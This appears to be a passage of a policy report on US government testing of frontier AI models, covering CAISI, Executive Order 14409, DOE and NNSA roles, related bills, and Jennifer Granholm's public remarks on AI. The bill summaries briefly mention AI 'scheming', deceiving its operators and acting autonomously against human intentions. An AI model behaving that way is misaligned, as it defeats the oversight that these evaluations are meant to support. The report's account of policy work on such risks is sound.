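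The AI Safety Institute also survived. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and people expected it to turn from safety towards speeding up AI, according to Axios' May 2026 article *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. But it kept testing models, and on 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI also continued, under terms CAISI had revised to fit America's AI Action Plan, Trump's 2025 strategy for AI, and instructions from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

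The new arrangement looks much like the old one. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI is the industry's main government contact for testing, and companies often give it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allow tests in classified environments. CAISI still convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, whose members regularly give feedback and may take part in the tests.

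By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's announcement does not name DOE or give the number of evaluations that involved other agencies or covered nuclear risk. The taskforce is therefore active, but it is unclear how much testing DOE does through it. Axios noted that CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, but that is evidence of CAISI's own work, not of joint testing with the laboratories.

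### Classified testing without a stated role for DOE

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed his own order on testing frontier models, Executive Order 14409. It was the first of his AI orders to give the government a role in proactively assessing what advanced systems can do, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026). Trump gave the Treasury, NSA and Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, in consultation with NIST and others. The director of NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier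 version of AI executive order* (2026).

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not name DOE or mention nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The agencies in charge may coordinate with others "as appropriate", so DOE could still contribute, particularly on threats to the electric grid. But the order gives the Secretary of Energy no specific task, whereas Biden's had put Granholm in charge of a broad set of security tests. The omission is reasonable enough for a narrow order about hacking, since NSA knows more about the subject, but it also means that a model could fall below the order's threshold and still be dangerous in the areas where DOE has the expertise.

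Nobody outside the government can easily check how the process works. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the administration had met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. The federation wants independent, federally funded research centres to assess the evaluation standards. The four centres it names as examples all work with the Defense Department already, and none is a DOE laboratory.

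DOE's partner at Commerce has become less stable. By November 2026 CAISI had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported. If the center does not resume publishing, outsiders will lose one of their few sources of information about the government's tests, including any that DOE helps to run.

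### Bills to put AI evaluation in DOE by law

Members of Congress have tried several times to write DOE's role into statute, which would be harder to undo than an executive order or an agreement between departments. The Department of Energy AI Act, a bill from July 2024, would have required the department to evaluate AI risks as part of a much larger research programme costing $2.4 billion a year for five years. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the bill as defunct in its entry *Department of Energy AI Act*.

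In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a much stricter bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require anyone developing a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a DOE evaluation programme. DOE could demand the system's code, training data and parameters. Developers who refused, or who released a system without taking part, would pay at least $1 million a day.

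The senators' bill does not require a model to pass any test, however, so a company that cooperated fully could release its model even if DOE found it alarming. The bill's immediate purpose is to collect evidence for Congress, and within 360 days the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing. The bill also covers loss of control and "scheming", in which an AI system deceives the people who run it. Under the 2024 agreement, Commerce leads the tests for loss of control, so DOE would need experts in AI behaviour as well as weapons. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* still showed no action since the day the bill was introduced and referred to a Senate committee.

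Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, introduced a narrower bill in July 2026. Their ATOMIC Act would set up a seven-year programme in DOE to evaluate advanced AI for nuclear risks, with a first report to Congress within a year. It would apply only to developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026). Deseret News (2026) named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as examples. A spending threshold is simple to apply, but it would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. The bill went to the House science committee just as the House left for its August recess (ExchangeMonitor, *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee*, 2026).

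This bill fits DOE's expertise better than the senators' bill does, and it would make mandatory roughly what NNSA has done with Anthropic voluntarily. It would not settle who leads on chemical and biological tests.

The only relevant provision Congress has passed, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, limits NNSA's spending on AI to the agency's nuclear security missions from that year on. Testing chatbots for nuclear weapons knowledge should qualify, but it is harder to count testing them for knowledge of pathogens as nuclear security work. Much of the 2024 agreement's value to Commerce, however, lay in DOE's ability to run such tests in secret.

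The provision leaves two ways around the limit, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*. Other parts of DOE may set up national security AI programmes, and outside bodies may use NNSA's resources for a lasting programme if they pay the full cost and don't disrupt its nuclear work. Commerce might therefore have to pay for some help that NNSA's laboratories could previously have given at their own expense under the agreement.

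## What Granholm said about the risks of AI

As energy secretary, Granholm often talked about AI but seldom about testing it for danger. She usually discussed the electricity it would need and the research it could speed up. She spoke most directly about its risks in October 2024, at a conference held by the chip maker NVIDIA, where she said the government had to keep "the bad guys" from misusing it.

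DOE also published several statements on AI under Granholm's name. Press officers usually draft such statements, which makes them better evidence of the department's position than of her own views.

### Workers and data

Granholm's opening statement in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy* (2023) does not mention AI. She spoke in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and asked for more money for nuclear weapons, non-proliferation and waste cleanup. Her opening statement a year later, in the committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy* (2024), does not mention AI either, although NNSA began red-teaming Claude that month. She did ask for money to respond to "new threats" in non-proliferation and counterterrorism, which could include AI. The committee planned a closed session after each hearing.

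Granholm's earliest known remark about a risk from AI came on 26 October 2023, four days before Biden signed the executive order, at a public meeting of the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, her group of outside experts. The *SEAB Public Meeting Agenda* (2023) lists half an hour for her update and questions, followed by a panel on AI moderated by Helena Fu. Granholm hoped that machine learning would make work better, but as factories returned to the United States, she wanted to be thoughtful about "how AI is going to affect the life of workers", the Department of Energy reported. This was a natural concern for a former governor of Michigan, but it had little to do with the weapons-related AI tests that Biden was about to assign to her.

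On 23 February 2024, Granholm and Senator Maria Cantwell met laboratory leaders and companies including Microsoft, Amazon and Intel in Seattle. According to GeekWire's *Can AI boost clean energy efforts*, Granholm proposed that they discuss building foundation models together, training 500 AI scientists, and the energy that AI would both save and use. She told the companies that DOE had more scientific data, classified and unclassified, than anyone else in the world. She was making a sales pitch, and presumably wasn't offering them the classified data.

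In the transcript of *Sec. Granholm AI Press Conference Remarks* (Cantwell, 2024), Granholm's only words are a figure about jobs. But she had evidently mentioned national security challenges, because Cantwell credited her with doing so. Cantwell also brought up deepfakes and foreign technology that could harm Americans. The organisers kept reporters out of the discussion, where participants talked about building cybersecurity into AI research from the start.

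### Electricity

Less than two weeks later, Granholm said at an Axios event that the demand for power from AI and cryptocurrencies was "literally keeping me up last night", as Dabbs reported in *Granholm on AI, climate law and solar 'big-footing'* (2024). This worry about the grid is the strongest concern about AI that she is known to have expressed.

In an interview later that month, Granholm said that AI "itself isn't a problem", since it could also be part of the solution, according to Axios' *Granholm eyes talks with Big Tech on AI power needs* (2024). She wanted faster talks with Microsoft, Google and Amazon about new sources of power, and DOE was exploring whether data centres could host small nuclear plants. She feared that the extra demand for electricity would undermine Biden's climate goals, according to Axios' *AI advances may frustrate U.S. climate goals as electric demand surges*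 (2024), and asked her advisory board to look into it. By the end of her term, the board had written three reports on AI, according to the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *SEAB Accomplishments Report (2021-2024)* (2025).

By August, Granholm was telling reporters "emphatically" that the country would have enough energy for AI, according to Axios' *Granholm confident in quenching AI's energy thirst*. She was less sure that the public would accept the cost. At a conference in Washington on 26 September, she urged AI companies to supply clean power for their own data centres, warning that nobody would want the centres built in the United States if "everyday citizens" had to pay (Dabbs, *Granholm*, 2024). After the November election, she told companies to "bring your own power" in Heatmap News' *Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm on What Comes After Biden's Climate Agenda*. In the same interview,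 she said the data centres should be in the United States for national security.

Granholm's favourite statistic, that AI alone would raise energy demand by 15% in the next few years, is doubtful. She gave the estimate in New York that September, Axios (2024) reported. In August, Axios had cited a forecast from the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit, that AI's share of US electricity consumption would grow from 4% in 2023 to 9% by 2030. If all other consumption stayed flat, that would add about 5.5% to the total. *One Page Summary of David M. Turk Testimony* (2025), which summarises her former deputy's later testimony to Congress, projects that data centres will use up to 12% of the country's electricity by 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023. On the same assumption, even this higher projection would add less than 9%. Fifteen per cent is more plausible as growth from all causes, including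 factories and electric cars.

Journalists, event hosts or DOE recorded Granholm talking about AI on at least nine occasions while she was in office. Electricity came up at all of them except the advisory board meeting. This is partly because an energy secretary mostly meets energy reporters. She also had more to announce about power plants than about tests in a top secret computing environment.

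### "Offense and defense"

The NVIDIA speech was the main exception, although electricity came up there too. Granholm spoke for 15 minutes in Washington to an audience from the AI industry and government. She noted that people talked a lot about both how dangerous and how great AI could be. Her answer was to use it "for both offense and defense". By offense she meant solving big problems such as climate change and cancer. As an example, she described how Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used AI to narrow 32 million candidate battery materials to 23 within weeks.

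For Granholm, defence meant keeping "the bad guys" from using AI to do harm, or at least being able to "detect and avert" such uses, according to GovCIO Media's *Energy Exploring AI in Clean Energy, Supercomputing*. The host's account, NVIDIA's *US Energy Secretary Highlights AI's Role in Science, Energy and Security* (2024), ends the quotation before "detect and avert", the part where she conceded that prevention might fail. NNSA and Anthropic later built their classifier on the same assumption, that some people will ask a model for help with a weapon and that those requests need to be detected.

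Her framing fits the task that Biden gave her department, since most of the listed threats involve people using a model's output to do harm. It fits less well with the department's assessment of energy infrastructure, published six months earlier, which also covered accidental AI failures. For example, a grid operator could lose power because an AI system made a mistake.

In a Department of Energy press release on 25 October, Granholm commented on Biden's National Security Memorandum, which had just given NNSA detailed orders to test AI models for nuclear risk. She discussed keeping American leadership in the most advanced models and powering the industry's rapid growth with clean energy, but did not mention the tests. Jill Hruby, the head of NNSA, said in the same release that the government "has a responsibility to evaluate" AI's potential impacts.

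When the Department of Energy announced its testing agreement with Commerce on 30 October, it quoted Granholm as saying that "we are committed to advancing AI safety". This is her plainest endorsement of safety work. The reason given is that the partnership would let Americans "confidently benefit" from AI, with no mention of what could go wrong.

### Loss of control, binding rules and slowing down

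Granholm does not appear to have spoken in public about people losing control of AI systems. This is only weak evidence of what she thought, because reporters quoted only parts of her speeches and she presumably heard much more in classified briefings. As energy secretary, she also had less reason to raise the subject, because Commerce led the tests for loss of control under the 2024 agreement.

She also doesn't seem to have called for binding rules on the companies that develop models. When she wanted something from them while in office, such as clean power for data centres, she urged them to provide it and pointed out that many were willing.

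Granholm's general position was that the United States should build more AI soon. She told reporters in August 2024 that DOE could help America become "the global AI powerhouse", and her statement on the National Security Memorandum called for rapid growth. She could still have supported a pause for one dangerous model.

### How Turk and Fu described the risks

Turk had been much more specific a year before the NVIDIA speech. He told senators that the country had to guard against "unintended behaviors" as well as malicious use, and that language models had developed new capabilities that researchers urgently needed to understand (*Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk*, 2023). He didn't elaborate on "unintended behaviors," which could include loss of control but could equally mean an ordinary malfunction.

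He said DOE was studying how AI could shorten the time a country needs to develop a nuclear weapon. He also said NNSA was already working with industry to analyse what models produced and to develop safeguards. This was seven weeks before the executive order and seven months before the tests of Claude, so the order expanded existing work.

Turk also gave two reasons why companies could not handle this alone. Intelligence agencies and the nuclear weapons laboratories hold much of the information about threats, so a company may not know which answers are dangerous. Companies also respond to their customers and may neglect harm to everyone else. Turk used the second reason to call for a partnership between government and industry, though it would support regulation at least as well.

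Fu also used technical language, but at the NVIDIA conference she used it mostly to describe what AI could do. She expected "big step changes in capabilities" and said developers would need DOE's scientific facilities to improve their models' reasoning, while the facilities would need AI. She said AI would help protect infrastructure and counter cyberattacks.

### FASST and the case for building AI in order to judge it

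Fu was also promoting a plan for DOE to build large AI systems of its own. Granholm had announced the roadmap for the plan, called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), in July 2024. DOE would prepare its scientific data for training, build more efficient AI supercomputers, train foundation models on them and apply the models to problems such as fusion and the grid. In the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Granholm promised "technological breakthroughs for decades to come".

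The announcement also includes a brief safety argument, that these systems would give "insight into properties of AI systems at scale". The argument has some merit, because researchers who train a model can change the data, save versions along the way and see when a dangerous ability appears, which they can't do by questioning a finished commercial model. DOE could even train a model on weapons data inside a classified facility to learn what a future public model might do if it developed the same knowledge without being given that data. This would help with the order's requirement for "near-term extrapolations" of AI's capabilities.

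Building large models would probably help DOE understand AI, but DOE doesn't have to build them to test other people's. NNSA tested Claude without building a rival to it, and the AI Safety Institute tested models without training large ones of its own. A model built for fusion research may also behave quite differently from a commercial chatbot.

The Department of Energy AI Act would have given FASST the authorisation it needed from Congress. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the bill in the same month as the roadmap. Its list of risks for DOE to evaluate went well beyond anything Granholm is known to have said. Besides weapons and malware, the list covered AI that deceives its operator or acts autonomously "in ways that conflict with human intentions". The bill also defined alignment, the field of research that tries to make AI behave as people intend.

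The funding was less balanced. The senators guaranteed at least $30 million a year to each of at least eight research centres, and at least a tenth of the budget to education and training, but set no minimum for evaluating risks. A secretary short of money could therefore have kept building models and cut back on testing them.

DOE's own history gives another reason to be wary of a department that both promotes AI and judges its dangers. In his testimony, Turk cited the Atomic Energy Commission, DOE's predecessor, as a model of a civilian agency with a dual mission. Congress broke up that commission in 1974, largely because critics objected to one agency both promoting nuclear power and regulating it. The conflict would have been milder under the Manchin bill, which didn't give DOE the power to license or ban models. But DOE wanted AI companies as partners in FASST and depended on their goodwill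 to get models for testing, so it had some incentive not to embarrass them.

Manchin's office had no progress on the bill to report in August 2024. His committee, Senate Energy and Natural Resources, held a hearing on 12 September titled *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2024), but that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing the bill.

In November 2025, Trump ordered DOE to build a large scientific AI system under the name Genesis Mission. Like FASST, it would use the laboratories' supercomputers and data. The plans are clearly similar, but that doesn't show how much of FASST the new administration reused.

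### The farewell and after

Granholm gave her farewell speech to the laboratories in Ames, Iowa, on 16 December 2024. She praised their work on fusion, vaccines, cancer treatments and the power system of a Mars rover. In the published text, *Secretary of Energy Jennifer M. Granholm Farewell Remarks* (2025), she mentions the laboratories' supercomputers but not AI. The omission may mean little, since she was celebrating decades of science, but she evidently did not feel she had to mention AI testing among their achievements.

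Since leaving office, she has continued to talk about AI mainly in terms of its electricity use. In an interview that the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee published as *Ranking Member Heinrich and Energy Secretary Granholm Interview with Heatmap News* (2026), she admitted that her department had not forecast the scale of demand from data centres, but she hoped that AI would speed up permits and grid connections, perhaps "leapfrogging over Congress". She did not discuss the dangers of the models themselves.

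She has become tougher on the companies, however. If she were running for office, she said, she would allow "no data centers in my state" unless developers paid for grid upgrades, brought clean energy, used water responsibly, cut their demand when the grid was strained, paid a fee if they left early and signed an agreement to benefit the local community. She suggested that the federal government set minimum requirements and that states add to them. When the interviewer, Robinson Meyer, asked whether developers would simply go to Texas, she replied that communities in both Republican and Democratic states had passed more than 100 moratoria on data centers and had "leverage right now".
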